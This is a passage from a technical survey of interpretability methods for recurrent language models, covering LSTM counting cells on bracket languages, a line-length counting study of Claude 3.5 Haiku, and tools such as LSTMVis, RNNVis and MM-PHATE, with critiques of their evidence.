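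They offer an explanation for only one of the eight failures. The suffix "-ion" should follow verbs, but the model preferred it after nouns. In the training text, words with "-ion" occur about 18,900 times and their bases without it only about 9,800 times, so "populat" usually appeared as the beginning of a noun. The part-of-speech probe's output is consistent with this. It labels "population" as a noun throughout, while its label for "renewable" changes from noun to verb at "renew" and then to adjective.

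The suffix test shows that the model's predictions at least partly follow a rule of English, but it does not connect the rule to the word cell or any other cell. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez say they were lucky to find a model with such readable behaviour, and they leave open whether another training run would produce a word cell.

Work on the hierarchical multiscale LSTM gives a reason to doubt that good prediction requires such readable boundaries. In this model, each layer except the top one outputs a 0 or a 1 at every step to mark whether a segment has ended. When a layer outputs a 1, the layer above updates, and the layer itself clears its stored value before it reads on. The segments are therefore explicit, with no need to search for a cell that marks them. Kádár, Chrupała and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Hierarchical Multiscale LSTM*, reproduced this design, removed or changed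 parts of it, and examined the segments that the different versions learned. They argue that segment quality does not correlate with how well the model predicts text.

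## Counting cells in languages whose rules are known

When a cell's activations are shown as colours over ordinary prose, the reader has to guess what the cell tracks, and several guesses usually fit. Artificial languages leave less room for guessing because the experimenter writes the rules and can work out what information a successful network must store. A simple example is $a^n b^n$, the set of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The network must predict three b's after "aaa" and four after "aaaa". If it were in the same state after both, it would process the following b's identically and get one of the two strings wrong. A network that handles every $n$ therefore needs a different state for each number of a's.

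This argument does not settle whether one cell or many hold the count, so the experimenter still has to look inside.

### A counter from the update equations

Brackets of a single type pose a similar problem. To know whether a closing bracket is allowed, a network has to keep track of the depth, the number of brackets still open. A cell can do this by adding 1 at every opening bracket and subtracting 1 at every closing one. If the forget gate $f$ and the input gate $i$ are both close to 1, the cell-state update reduces to $c_t \approx c_{t-1} + g_t$, and the candidate $g$ only has to be close to +1 or −1 depending on the bracket. Let $x_t$ be +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. Then these weights are enough:

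$$f_t = i_t = \sigma(10), \quad g_t = \tanh(10x_t).$$

If the text also contains other characters, the input gate can shut at those and the cell keeps its value. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, describe this construction. Starting from zero, the cell goes through these values on a ten-character string:

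| Character | ( | ( | ( | ) | ( | ( | ) | ) | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g_t$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| $c_t$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| $\tanh(c_t)$ | 0.762 | 0.964 | 0.995 | 0.964 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.964 | 0.762 | 0.000 |

Counting needs a forget gate much closer to 1 than remembering a quotation does. At $f = 0.99$, a hundred opening brackets bring the cell to only 63, because it loses 1% of its contents at every step. As the brackets close, the cell reaches zero after about 49 closing brackets, when 51 are still open.

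### Depth in the cell state and in the hidden state

The cell's value reaches the rest of the network only through tanh and the output gate, and tanh compresses large values. In the table, depths 3 and 4 differ by 1 in $c$ but by less than 0.005 after tanh, while depths 0 and 1 still differ by 0.76. A plot of $c$ would show a staircase, but a plot of $h$ with the output gate open would look more like a switch that is on whenever any bracket is open.

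In balanced brackets, a closing bracket is allowed at any depth above zero, so the network only has to distinguish zero from nonzero depth. Weiss and colleagues note that checking a counter against zero is easy through tanh, but comparing two counters is unreliable. A plot of the cell state $c$ may therefore show a difference between depths 3 and 4 that the network can barely use.

Smaller steps would make the depths easier to tell apart. If each bracket changed $c$ by 0.1, depths 3 and 4 would give 0.29 and 0.38 after tanh. But the input gate or the candidate would have to stay at an intermediate value, which is harder to keep steady than an extreme one. Raising a gate's input from 10 to 11 changes the gate by less than 0.00003, whereas raising it from 0 to 1 changes the gate from 0.50 to 0.73.

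### Why a GRU cannot count in equal steps

A GRU's new state is a weighted average of its old state and a candidate, with weights set by the update gate $z$, so it always lies between the two. The candidate is the output of a tanh, which lies between −1 and 1, so a state that starts at 0 can never leave that range. A GRU cell therefore cannot add 1 at every opening bracket. It could add a smaller amount, but at any fixed numerical precision only a limited number of steps fit in the range.

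Weiss and colleagues mention another scheme, in which the cell divides its value by a constant at each symbol. With $z = 0.5$ and a candidate of 0, the value halves. They say the GRU could not reverse this and would need a second counter for counting down. For small values, however, a GRU can approximately reverse the division. If the reset gate is open and the cell's recurrent weight is 3, the candidate is $\tanh(3h) \approx 3h$, and with $z = 0.5$ the new value is about the average of $h$ and $3h$, which is $2h$. A GRU cell that starts at 0.05 could therefore halve its value at opening brackets and roughly double it at closing ones.

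So the case against the GRU is about unlimited counting and stability. The halving scheme needs $z$ to stay near 0.5, where it is sensitive to small changes in its input, while the LSTM counter only needs gates at their extremes. Plain tanh networks also have bounded states, and they too can learn to count over a limited range. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* (Rodríguez, 2001) describes some that store the count indirectly, in state trajectories that respond to slight displacements.

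### The counters that training finds

An LSTM can hold a counter, but training will not necessarily produce one. In *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages*, Gers and Schmidhuber reported that their LSTMs were, to their knowledge, the first recurrent networks to learn $a^n b^n c^n$, where three letters must occur equally often. *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2023) lists the best results from Gers and Schmidhuber's 2001 journal article. An LSTM trained on $a^n b^n$ up to $n = 30$ was correct up to $n = 1,000$, and one trained on $a^n b^n c^n$ up to $n = 40$ was correct up to $n = 500$.

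*Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, a follow-up by Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, describes how such networks solve the three-letter language. The networks had only two cells, with extra connections that let the gates read the cell state $c$ directly. In general, one cell counted up on a's and down on b's, and the other did the same for b's and c's. After ordinary gradient training on strings up to $n = 10$, the networks were correct up to $n = 28$ on average. With a training method based on Kalman filters, the average rose to 434 and the best network reached 2,743. The design was the same in both cases, so the limit of 28 came from the weights that gradient training had found.

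Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten cells each to accept correct strings and reject incorrect ones. They used values of $n$ up to 100 for the two-letter language and up to 50 for the three-letter one.

| Language | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| $a^n b^n$ | Correct up to $n = 256$, then accepts one b too many instead | Accepts one b too many from $n = 39$; rejects correct strings from $n = 199$ |
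| $a^n b^n c^n$ | Correct up to $n = 100$; rejects correct strings above 120 | Accepts 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's; rejects correct strings above $n = 63$ |

Weiss and colleagues' plots of the cell states showed clear counting cells in the LSTMs, one for the first language and two for the second. The GRU plots showed no units dedicated to counting. On $a^{1000}b^{1000}$ the LSTM gave the wrong answer, but its counting cell still rose through the a's and fell through the b's, so a reader who saw only the plot would have thought the network had mastered the rule.

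They trace the errors to gates that do not quite reach their extreme values. A cell might add 0.99 for each a and subtract 0.98 for each b. After 100 of each, 1.00 would be left over, the same amount that one unmatched a would leave in a perfect counter, so the network would predict one more b. The LSTM made this kind of error, though it got as far as 256, so its drift must have been smaller than in this example or its tolerance larger. Rounding is an unlikely cause, since even 16-bit numbers can hold far larger counts, as Lan and colleagues note.

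Weiss and colleagues also report accuracy on random test strings. The LSTM scored 100% on the two-letter language and 98.6% on the three-letter one, while the GRU scored 87.0% and 86.9%. The researchers made the strings by shifting the number of each letter independently by between −2 and 2. If each whole-number shift was equally likely, only about 1 in 25 of the three-letter strings belonged to the language, so a network that rejected every string would have scored about 96%, higher than the GRU.

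*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) describes a hand-built LSTM with three cells that gives the right probabilities on $a^n b^n$ for every $n$. The best trained network it was compared with first fails at $n = 73$. The training objective may partly explain this gap. In the paper, Lan and colleagues cite work on simpler recurrent networks which found that the exact counting weights were not an optimum of the standard loss functions, so training would tend to move away from them.

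### One counter for each type of bracket

In $a^n b^n$ the count rises through the $a$s and then falls through the $b$s. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) tested strings in which the count can switch between rising and falling many times. At every character the network had to predict all the characters that could come next, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction was right. Training strings had up to 50 characters, and the long test strings had 52 to 100.

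They used two kinds of rule for strings with several types of bracket. The shuffled rule only requires each type to balance on its own, so it allows "([)]". The nested rule also requires the most recently opened bracket to close first, which rules that string out. The table gives the percentage of long test strings that each kind of network got right, taking the median of ten networks.

| Task | Cells | LSTM | GRU | Plain tanh |
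|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type | 3 | 100 | 84.38 | 7.19 |
| Two types, shuffled | 4 | 99.35 | 93.12 | 2.75 |
| Six types, shuffled | 8 | 98.14 | 85.14 | 0.15 |
| Two types, nested | 4 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

For the task with six shuffled types, Suzgun and colleagues plotted the cell states of a successful LSTM next to the true depth of each type. Six of the eight cells closely followed one depth each. In some networks, other cells counted the length of the string, which the task does not require.

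Finding six cells that match six known depths is much stronger evidence than finding one cell that seems to match a label someone thought of while looking at it. But it is still decoding, because Suzgun and colleagues did not change any cell. A sharp test would be to clamp the square-bracket counter at zero while a square bracket is open. The network should then stop predicting "]" but still predict the other five closing brackets correctly.

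A smaller network provides some evidence, without any clamping, that predictions depend on a counting cell. Suzgun and colleagues found that an LSTM with a single cell could learn one type of bracket, and that its cell counted up and down as expected. The input at each step is only the current character, so the network has nowhere else to keep the depth, and its correct predictions must depend on that cell.

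Counters cannot enforce the nested rule because they don't record the order in which brackets opened. After "([" the next closing bracket must be "]", and after "[(" it must be ")", but both leave one round and one square bracket open. At depth 10 there are 1,024 possible orders and only 11 possible pairs of counts. Weiss and colleagues prove a related limit, that a machine with $k$ counters and $|Q|$ other states cannot recognise palindromes. After $m$ characters it can be in at most $|Q|(2m+1)^k$ configurations, but it must distinguish $2^m$ possible first halves, which is a larger number once $m$ is large enough.

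According to Suzgun and colleagues, the strings for the two-type shuffled task came from the same grammar as the nested ones, and only the correct answers differed. The strings are therefore unlikely to explain the contrast between 99.35% and 0.20%. The best nested LSTM got 48.24% of the short test strings right, but only 1.46% of the long ones. But these networks had only four cells, so the result does not rule out that a larger LSTM could follow nesting to a limited depth.

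A high score on an easier version of the nested task can be misleading. Suzgun and colleagues had a four-cell LSTM predict only the last closing bracket of a string, and it achieved perfect accuracy. However, its cell states suggested some complicated form of counting, and the researchers did not conclude that it had learned the nested language.

The one-type result also has a limit. Suzgun and colleagues describe the LSTMs as capable of unbounded counting, but they used strings of at most 100 characters. Lan and colleagues cite a later study in which LSTMs trained on the same language made wrong predictions on strings shorter than 1,000 characters.

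### Reading the time step from a memory task

A network may also learn to count when its task doesn't require a number as output. In *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data*, Liu, Levy and colleagues (2018) trained LSTMs to read a sequence of words and name the middle one. All sequences for a given network had the same length, so it could solve the task by counting to the middle, storing that word and ignoring the rest. The test sequences were random strings of the 100 rarest words, which prevented the network from guessing a likely word from its neighbours.

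Liu and colleagues examined a 100-cell network that had trained on ordinary English and perfectly recalled the middle word of 300-word sequences. A linear regression on the whole cell state predicted the number of words read so far with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.998. The best single cells, numbers 77 and 61, reached 0.919 and 0.901. In a plot for one test sequence, the values of both cells rose steadily until the target word and then dropped to nearly 0.

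The plot and the single-cell scores are inconsistent if the regression covered the whole sequence. A cell that climbed for 150 steps and stayed at 0 for the next 150 would have an $R^2$ of about 0.2. The higher reported scores presumably cover the steps before the target. If so, the regression is typically off by about 2 steps when it uses the whole state and by about 12 when it uses only cell 77.

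The network must store exactly the right word, but it doesn't need an accurate linear readout at every step to do so, so an error of 12 steps is not necessarily too large. A cell could follow a curve that a straight line fits badly and still reach a particular value exactly at the middle word. The network might also combine cell 77 with many others. The regression cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

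Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the LSTM solves the task by "explicitly using a subset of its neurons to count timesteps". The drop at the target makes this plausible, but they report no ablation or clamping experiments. Elapsed time is easy to decode from a recurrent network even if the network doesn't use it. For example, if a cell receives the same small input at every step and slowly approaches a limit, you can tell from its value how long the network has been running.

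Shifting the count would test whether the network uses it. Suppose the experimenter sets the counting cells back by ten steps shortly before the middle of the sequence. If those cells determine when the network stores a word, it should now output the word ten places after the middle. If it still outputs the middle word, the count is either unused or duplicated in other cells. Networks that fail at the task would provide a further comparison. Liu and colleagues found that LSTMs trained on uniformly random words failed on sequences longer than 10. If the time step could be predicted just as well from those networks' cell states, an $R^2$ of 0.998 would be little evidence of how the successful network works.

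### How a transformer counts characters in a line

In October 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a study that applies this kind of test to a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), the archival version, examines how the model determines where to break a line in text of fixed width. Haiku is a transformer, so it does not carry a cell state from one step to the next. At each position it computes a new vector through a series of layers, and parts called attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. Its input is split into tokens, chunks of text that often contain several characters, so it also has to compute their lengths.

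The researchers removed the line breaks from a range of prose and rewrapped it at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku gave the correct breaks high probability. To predict a break, the model needs the number of characters already in the line, the line width and the length of the next word.

A linear probe, fitted to the vectors after an early layer, recovered the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, rather than the straight line along which the toy bracket cell stores its count. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between these averages. The researchers also split the vectors into more readable components and found ten that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Usually two are active at once, and together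 they give the position on the curve.

Gurnee and colleagues offer two reasons for the extra dimensions. First, if 150 positions lay on one straight line, either the ends would be very far apart or neighbouring counts would be too close to distinguish. A curve through six dimensions can keep neighbours distinct without very large values. Second, the model must compare the count with the line width. If each were a single number, an attention head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing with no natural point at which to break the line. With curves, the head can rotate one against the other so that they align when the count is slightly below the width. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they estimate how many characters remain.

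The researchers then removed the directions that carry the count at one early layer and compared the effect with removing the same number of random directions. The loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. In a more precise test, they took a line that had reached 42 characters and whose next word, "aluminum", no longer fitted. They replaced the average vector for the true count with the average for other counts. Changing only the six-dimensional part at three early layers was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.

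The researchers also found an input that disturbs the count without changing the line's length. In files that list changes to code, the characters "@@" mark a place where counting may need to restart. When the researchers inserted these characters into ordinary prose, some counting heads attended to them as well as to the previous line break, and Haiku no longer predicted the break correctly. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

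When all full lines are about equally long, as in *War and Peace*, a low value in a steadily declining cell, like the line-length cell of 2015, could signal the end of a line. Haiku must handle many line widths, so no fixed count can signal the end of a line. It also has no stored value to reduce. Several heads in the first two layers estimate the character count from the number of tokens since the last break and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads across the two layers reach 0.97.

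Gurnee and colleagues started with one-dimensional probes and direct interventions, but made little progress. They had not yet separated the count in the current line from the line width, and had not expected the model to represent the width only at line breaks. Although they could state the task's rule exactly, they first had to find out which quantities the model represented and where.

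## LSTMVis: searching a text for similar hidden-state patterns

With ordinary text, a researcher does not know in advance which properties a network stores or which cells store them. LSTMVis is a program for finding candidate properties and cells. The user picks a phrase, and the program lists the cells that stay active throughout it and searches a large text for other passages where the same cells are active. If those passages share a property, such as all being noun phrases, the user can hypothesise that the cells may track it. *Visual Analysis of Hidden State Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) introduced the program, and a journal published an extended version in 2018.

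LSTMVis reads a file of recorded values and does not run the network, so it works with any software and any kind of sequence. The values can come from the hidden state $h$, the cell state $c$ or the gates, although the paper by Strobelt and colleagues calls all of these vectors "hidden states". They found cell states easier to work with, so most of the patterns in their examples are in $c$.

### From a phrase to a set of cells

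LSTMVis draws one line per cell, with the words on the horizontal axis and the cell's value on the vertical axis. Strobelt and colleagues first tried a heat map, with one row per cell and colour for the value. They dropped it because it became unreadable with many cells, colour is a poor way to show exact values, and the layout drew attention to neighbouring rows, whose order is arbitrary.

Hundreds of lines on top of each other are also hard to read, so the user narrows them down by marking a phrase and setting a threshold $\ell$. A cell is "on" at a word if its value is at least $\ell$. The program keeps the cells that are on at every word of the phrase:

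$$S_1 = \{k : c_{t,k} \ge \ell \text{ for every step } t \text{ in the phrase}\}.$$

Suppose a text contains "bought the old house yesterday", and the user marks "the old house" and sets the threshold to 0.3. Here are some invented values for five cells:

| Cell | bought | the | old | house | yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
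| 7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| 12 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The selected set is {3, 7, 12}. Cell 5 is excluded because it falls below the threshold at "old", and cell 9 because its values are negative. The user can also require the cells to be off at the word just before the phrase, just after it, or both. Requiring them to be off at "yesterday" would remove cell 7 and leave {3, 12}, the cells that turn off when the phrase ends.

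### Ranking the other passages

The program then looks for passages in which a similar set of cells stays on. For a passage from step $a$ to step $b$, it collects the set $S_2$ of all cells that are on at every step. It ranks passages by the number of cells they share with the selection, $|S_1 \cap S_2|$. If two passages tie, the one with fewer additional "on" cells, and therefore the smaller union $|S_1 \cup S_2|$, comes first. If they still tie, the longer one comes first.

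For the selection {3, 7, 12}, three candidate passages would rank like this:

| Passage | Cells on throughout | Shared cells | Size of union | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 7, 12, 20 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 3, 7, 12, 15, 18, 40 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 3, 7 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Passage B ranks above C even though half of its cells are not in the selection, because extra cells only matter in a tie. Dividing the number of shared cells by the number in the union would score B at 0.50 and C at 0.67, which would reverse their order. Under the program's rule, a passage with a hundred cells on can rank above a nearly exact match.

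The rule that a cell counts only if it is on at every word also affects the length of the matches. Extending a passage can remove cells but never add them, so ranking by the number of shared cells favours short passages, although both tie-breaks favour long ones.

A text of a million words contains about 500 billion passages, too many to score, so LSTMVis scores only those in which some minimum number of the selected cells are on. It finds these quickly by storing the stretches over which each cell is on, which avoids checking every word. It then shows the 50 best matches, shades each word by how many of the selected cells are on there, and can add rows of labels such as parts of speech.

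LSTMVis matches passages of text as read by one network, not cells in two networks. A user can load a second network and look at it in the same way, but the set {3, 7, 12} from the first network is meaningless in the second, and finding corresponding cells requires a different procedure.

### Brackets, phrases, chords and DNA

Strobelt and colleagues first tried LSTMVis on an artificial language of brackets and digits, nested at most four levels deep. Each digit gives the nesting level at its position. They trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 cells, and the plot showed its cell states changing mostly at brackets. When they selected an opening bracket followed by a 4, several cells were active there and elsewhere at the fourth level, including at an empty pair of brackets.

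The empty pair contains no 4, so these cells do not simply respond to that digit. But the network may not be counting from the start of the string, because it could take the level from the last digit and adjust it for any brackets since then. The matches also depend on the threshold. If a cell stores the depth in steps of 1, as the hand-built counter does, a threshold of 0.3 finds every position inside a bracket, and only a threshold between 3 and 4 isolates the fourth level.

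For real text, the LSTMVis paper uses a word-level model with two layers of 650 cells, trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text with grammatical labels. One search started from the phrase "a very marked improvement" and kept only cells that turned off at "improvement". All the matches shown in the paper are noun phrases, and they start with different words. Another search started from "has invited", without requiring the cells to turn off, and found the beginnings of other verb phrases.

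Strobelt and colleagues then checked this pattern outside the program. They computed the set of "on" cells for every noun and verb phrase in the labelled part of the text and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a collection of vectors varies most. In the plot, noun phrases and verb phrases largely separate. PCA doesn't use the labels, so the separation was not fitted to them. The check also covers every phrase in the sample instead of a few good matches.

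But the plot does not show that the network represents phrases. Noun phrases tend to contain articles, adjectives and nouns, while verb phrases contain verbs and auxiliaries. If cells respond to the class of the current word, different cells will be on in the two kinds of phrase even if the network does not represent where phrases begin or end. One could test this by predicting the phrase type from the word classes alone, then checking whether adding the cell states improves the prediction, especially at phrase boundaries.

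Single cells were easier to interpret in a model of music. Strobelt and colleagues collected 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs and trained an LSTM to predict the next chord. They found cells that turn on when a common progression starts and stay on until it resolves. One of them follows variants of I–V–vi–IV, where the Roman numerals give each chord's position in the scale. The network received chord names, not numerals, so the same progression in two keys consists of different symbols. Counting how often the cell turns on in each key would show whether it responds to the progression or to particular chord names.

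The 2018 version adds an example with DNA binding sites, the places on a DNA strand where proteins attach. Strobelt and colleagues report that readable single cells were rare in both the text and the biological data. In text, the exceptions were cells for quotation marks, brackets and commas. This rarity agrees with the low informal estimates from the character-level models and is the main reason to search with sets of cells.

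Strobelt and colleagues evaluated LSTMVis by putting it online with its source code and collecting comments, feature requests and reports of use. One user was a high-school student learning about recurrent networks, and one group used it to study vague language in website privacy policies. Strobelt and colleagues also cite *Predicting Process Behaviour using Deep Learning* (Evermann, Rehse and Fettke, 2016) as an application of LSTMVis. Evermann, Rehse and Fettke trained a two-layer LSTM to predict the next event in a business process. They treated each event, such as Jane Doe starting to repair a widget, as a word, and the whole series of events in a case as a sentence.

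Evermann and colleagues measured how much information one event in their logs gives about another some distance away. This information fell exponentially with distance, while in English it falls more slowly. They point out that simpler models without long memory can handle such data. A pattern of cells in this network may therefore reflect only the last few events, even if the pattern recurs throughout the log.

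### What a search with a threshold can miss

LSTMVis treats a cell at −0.9 the same as a cell at 0. But a cell's sign is arbitrary, so a quotation cell could be at either −0.9 or 0.9 inside quotations. If the signs are random, a search for cells that are on inside quotations will miss about half of the quotation cells. Since the program only needs a file of values, a user can fix this by adding a copy of every cell with its sign reversed, though this doubles the number of lines.

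A network can also spread information over several cells without keeping each of them on throughout a phrase. Suppose two cells have the values 0.5 and 0.1 at one word and 0.1 and 0.5 at the next. A later layer that adds them receives 0.6 both times. But with a threshold of 0.3, neither cell is on at both words, so the program finds nothing.

Strobelt and colleagues acknowledge that the plot becomes hard to read with more than 500 cells, and each layer of their own Penn Treebank model has 650.

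The user's choices are a more serious concern for drawing conclusions from the matches. The user chooses the phrase, the threshold and the conditions before and after the phrase, and can remove individual cells from the set. After enough attempts, some combination will produce a list that seems to have a theme. The list shows only the 50 best matches, so it leaves out the noun phrases where the selected cells are off. It also gives no baseline, and noun phrases are so common in newspaper text that many would appear in a random sample.

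Strobelt and colleagues say that the tool "cannot confirm or deny this type of hypothesis" and intend it as a source of clues. To test a clue, one would fix the set of cells and the threshold, then count in new text how many matches are noun phrases and how many of the text's noun phrases were matched. LSTMVis cannot ablate or clamp the cells because it works from a file of recorded values.

### RNNVis and the average response to a word

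Ming, Cao and colleagues criticise LSTMVis's line plot for not scaling to hundreds or thousands of cells in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017). They also found that almost every cell changes at almost every word, so a handful of selected cells shows only part of the layer's behaviour. Their program, RNNVis, summarises the whole layer before the user selects anything.

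It starts by measuring how each word changes each cell. For an LSTM, the response of cell $k$ to word $w$ is its average change over all the places where $w$ occurs:

$$\hat{s}_k(w) = \frac{1}{N_w} \sum_{t:\, x_t = w} (c_{t,k} - c_{t-1,k}),$$

where $N_w$ is the number of occurrences. If a cell changes by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 at three occurrences of "he", its response to "he" is 0.4. This produces a table with a row for every word and a column for every cell. A method called co-clustering then groups rows and columns at the same time, so that each group of words is paired with a group of cells that respond to it. RNNVis draws the words as word clouds and the cells as blocks of small squares, and it can display about two thousand cells in up to 20 groups.

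In a small LSTM with two layers of 200 cells, RNNVis put prepositions such as "with" and "for" in one group and modal verbs such as "would" and "could" in another. Cells 48 and 123 responded to verbs such as "buy" and "sell" with opposite signs. LSTMVis could have found only one of these cells from a phrase containing the verbs. RNNVis keeps the sign of each response, and when it summarises a group of cells, it adds the positive and negative values separately so that they do not cancel.

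Averaging a cell's responses over occurrences can hide what the cell does. The quotation cell built by hand rises by 1 at an opening quotation mark and falls by 1 at a closing one. If both marks are the same character and occur equally often, the cell's average response to that character is zero. Its response to every other character is close to zero, so the cell would appear to do nothing. RNNVis can also show the spread of a cell's responses to a chosen word, which would reveal the two opposite reactions, but the user would have to know to choose the quotation mark.

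Ming and colleagues used the program to compare kinds of network. A plain tanh network changed its state much more strongly at each word than an LSTM of the same size. They suggest that the LSTM's small updates contribute to its long memory, which fits the additive update of the cell state. They also found the GRU's responses closer to the LSTM's in shape and range, but their suggestion that this may explain why the two perform similarly is less convincing. In their own results, the two-layer GRU with 600 cells per layer had a test perplexity of 116.4, close to the plain network's 119.9 and far from the 93.5 of the LSTM of the same size.

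The program was more useful for finding a fault in the training data. A GRU with 50 cells, trained to classify restaurant reviews as positive or negative, had a test accuracy of 88.6%. The display of its strongest words lacked obvious negative ones such as "bad" and "worst". One of the researchers checked the data and found about three positive reviews for every negative one. After the team balanced the data by repeating negative reviews and retrained the network, those words appeared and accuracy rose to 91.9%. But if they repeated reviews before splitting the data, copies could have ended up in both the training and test sets and inflated the second figure.

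Four outside experts also tried RNNVis on these two networks and guessed which one performed better. All four were right, which would happen by chance one time in 16. One of them had at first mistaken the groups of cells for layers of the network.

### Showing a state by the words it predicts

LSTMVis and RNNVis relate cells to the text the network has read, whereas Sawatzky, Bergner and Popowich (2019), in *Visualizing RNN States with Predictive Semantic Encodings*, relate a whole vector to the text that comes next. They trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 cells on the Penn Treebank and recorded 17 kinds of vector: the representation of the input word, and eight vectors in each layer, including the gates, the cell state and the hidden state. For each kind, they trained a separate linear classifier to predict the next word from that vector alone. The display shows the most probable words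 as small bars, next to a rectangle whose colour indicates the dominant part of speech. The colour is paler when the probability is spread more evenly over parts of speech.

This makes different parts of the network comparable, because every vector becomes a list of likely next words. The user doesn't have to choose a threshold, and a negative value counts as much as a positive one. The classifier can also detect information that is spread over many cells.

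The display separates the old content that survives the forget gate, $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$, from the new content, $i_t \odot g_t$. Sawatzky and colleagues looked at the second layer just after the network read "she" in a sentence where "she emphasized" follows a quotation. The old content still pointed weakly to a noun as the next word, but the new content pointed to a verb, as did the sum of the two, which is the new cell state. They interpret this as the new content overriding the old.

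Their own accuracy test weakens this reading, because the example relies on the classifiers for the second layer's cell state and the old content that feeds into it. These two classifiers had perplexities several orders of magnitude higher than those for any other vector. The classifier for the second layer's hidden state reached a perplexity of 70, close to the network's 66.5. This is a useful check on the training procedure, because the network itself predicts words from this vector with a linear layer.

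Sawatzky and colleagues attribute the high perplexities to the role of the cell state, which holds information for later steps and needs the output gate to select what is relevant now. That is probably part of the reason, but the classifiers also seem to have fitted the cell-state vectors badly, perhaps because their values can grow far beyond 1. The vocabulary has 14,787 words, so a classifier that ignored its input and gave every word the same probability would have a perplexity of 14,787, about 200 times the best result. A classifier several orders of magnitude worse than the others is therefore doing no better than that, and possibly worse.

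The result still matters for LSTMVis, which its makers mostly use with cell states. A user who cares about predictions should repeat the search with $h$.

### Clustering whole states at the ends of words

A search that starts from a phrase the user chooses can only find patterns the user thought to look for. Hiebert, Peterson and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Word-Level Hidden State Behaviour of Character-Level LSTM Language Models*, used a clustering algorithm to group the states, then looked for what the states in each group had in common. They trained a character-level LSTM with three layers of 512 cells on *War and Peace*. Its loss on held-out text was 1.15 in the units Karpathy and colleagues used, slightly worse than their 1.082 on a different part of the novel.

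The algorithm, HDBSCAN, looks for dense regions of points. It does not require the number of clusters in advance and leaves out points that fit nowhere. Hiebert and colleagues first applied it to the third layer's hidden states at 50,000 consecutive characters. Many clusters reflected spelling, such as letters often followed by an "h". Clusters at spaces reflected the word that had just ended, so the team repeated the analysis with only the spaces and line breaks in the first 250,000 characters and obtained 70 clusters. They also ran a part-of-speech tagger over the text and calculated each cluster's precision and recall for each part of speech, measures that LSTMVis does not report.

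One cluster contained 89.9% of the modal verbs in the text, such as "will" and "could". Its precision was 59.2%, or about 80% if corrected for the tagger labelling words like "don't" as nouns. Another contained only past-tense verbs, such as "asked" and "replied", right after a quotation. It covered only 4.5% of all past-tense verbs, so it is better described as a cluster for reporting speech than for the past tense. A third contained the possessive "'s" but not the "'s" that stands for "is". The last two characters are the same in both, so the state must also reflect earlier context.

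These are the most interesting examples, and Hiebert and colleagues say they did not choose them to be typical. The clustering mostly recovered little more than what the network had just read, since 71% of the clusters contained only one or two different words or depended on the preceding punctuation. All the clustered text came from the training data, so some of the regularities might be weaker on new text.

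Hiebert and colleagues also made a vector for each word by averaging the states at the spaces after it. "Deck" occurs once in the novel, as a verb, and its nearest neighbours were "delve", "dwell", "descry", "deny" and "decide". All five are verbs starting with "d", so the state contains information about both spelling and grammar. Since the spelling of "deck" doesn't indicate that it is a verb, they attribute the grammatical information to the preceding "do not". However, because "deck" occurs only once, its vector is a single state that still holds traces of "do not". This shows that the network recognised a verb at that point, but not that it had learned a lasting fact about "deck".

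### Following cells through training

All of these methods examine a network after training. MM-PHATE, introduced in *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues, 2024), maps how cells change while the network learns. It records every cell's value at each time step for a set of sample inputs, and repeats this after each pass over the training data. Each point on the map stands for one cell at one time step after one pass.

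The method connects points that represent different cells at the same time step and pass, according to how similarly the cells respond to the sample inputs. It also connects points that represent the same cell at different time steps and passes, again by similarity. PHATE, an existing technique, then models random walks along these connections and places points close together if walks from them tend to reach the same places.

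Xie and colleagues applied MM-PHATE to an LSTM with 20 cells that predicted the direction in which a monkey was reaching from recordings of its brain activity. To check the map, they took each cell's five nearest neighbours among the cells at the same time step and counted how many were still its neighbours on the map. MM-PHATE preserved 62% of them. The next best method, t-SNE, preserved 44%, and three others preserved about 29%. A random map would preserve about 26% (5 of the 19 other cells), so those three did hardly better than chance.

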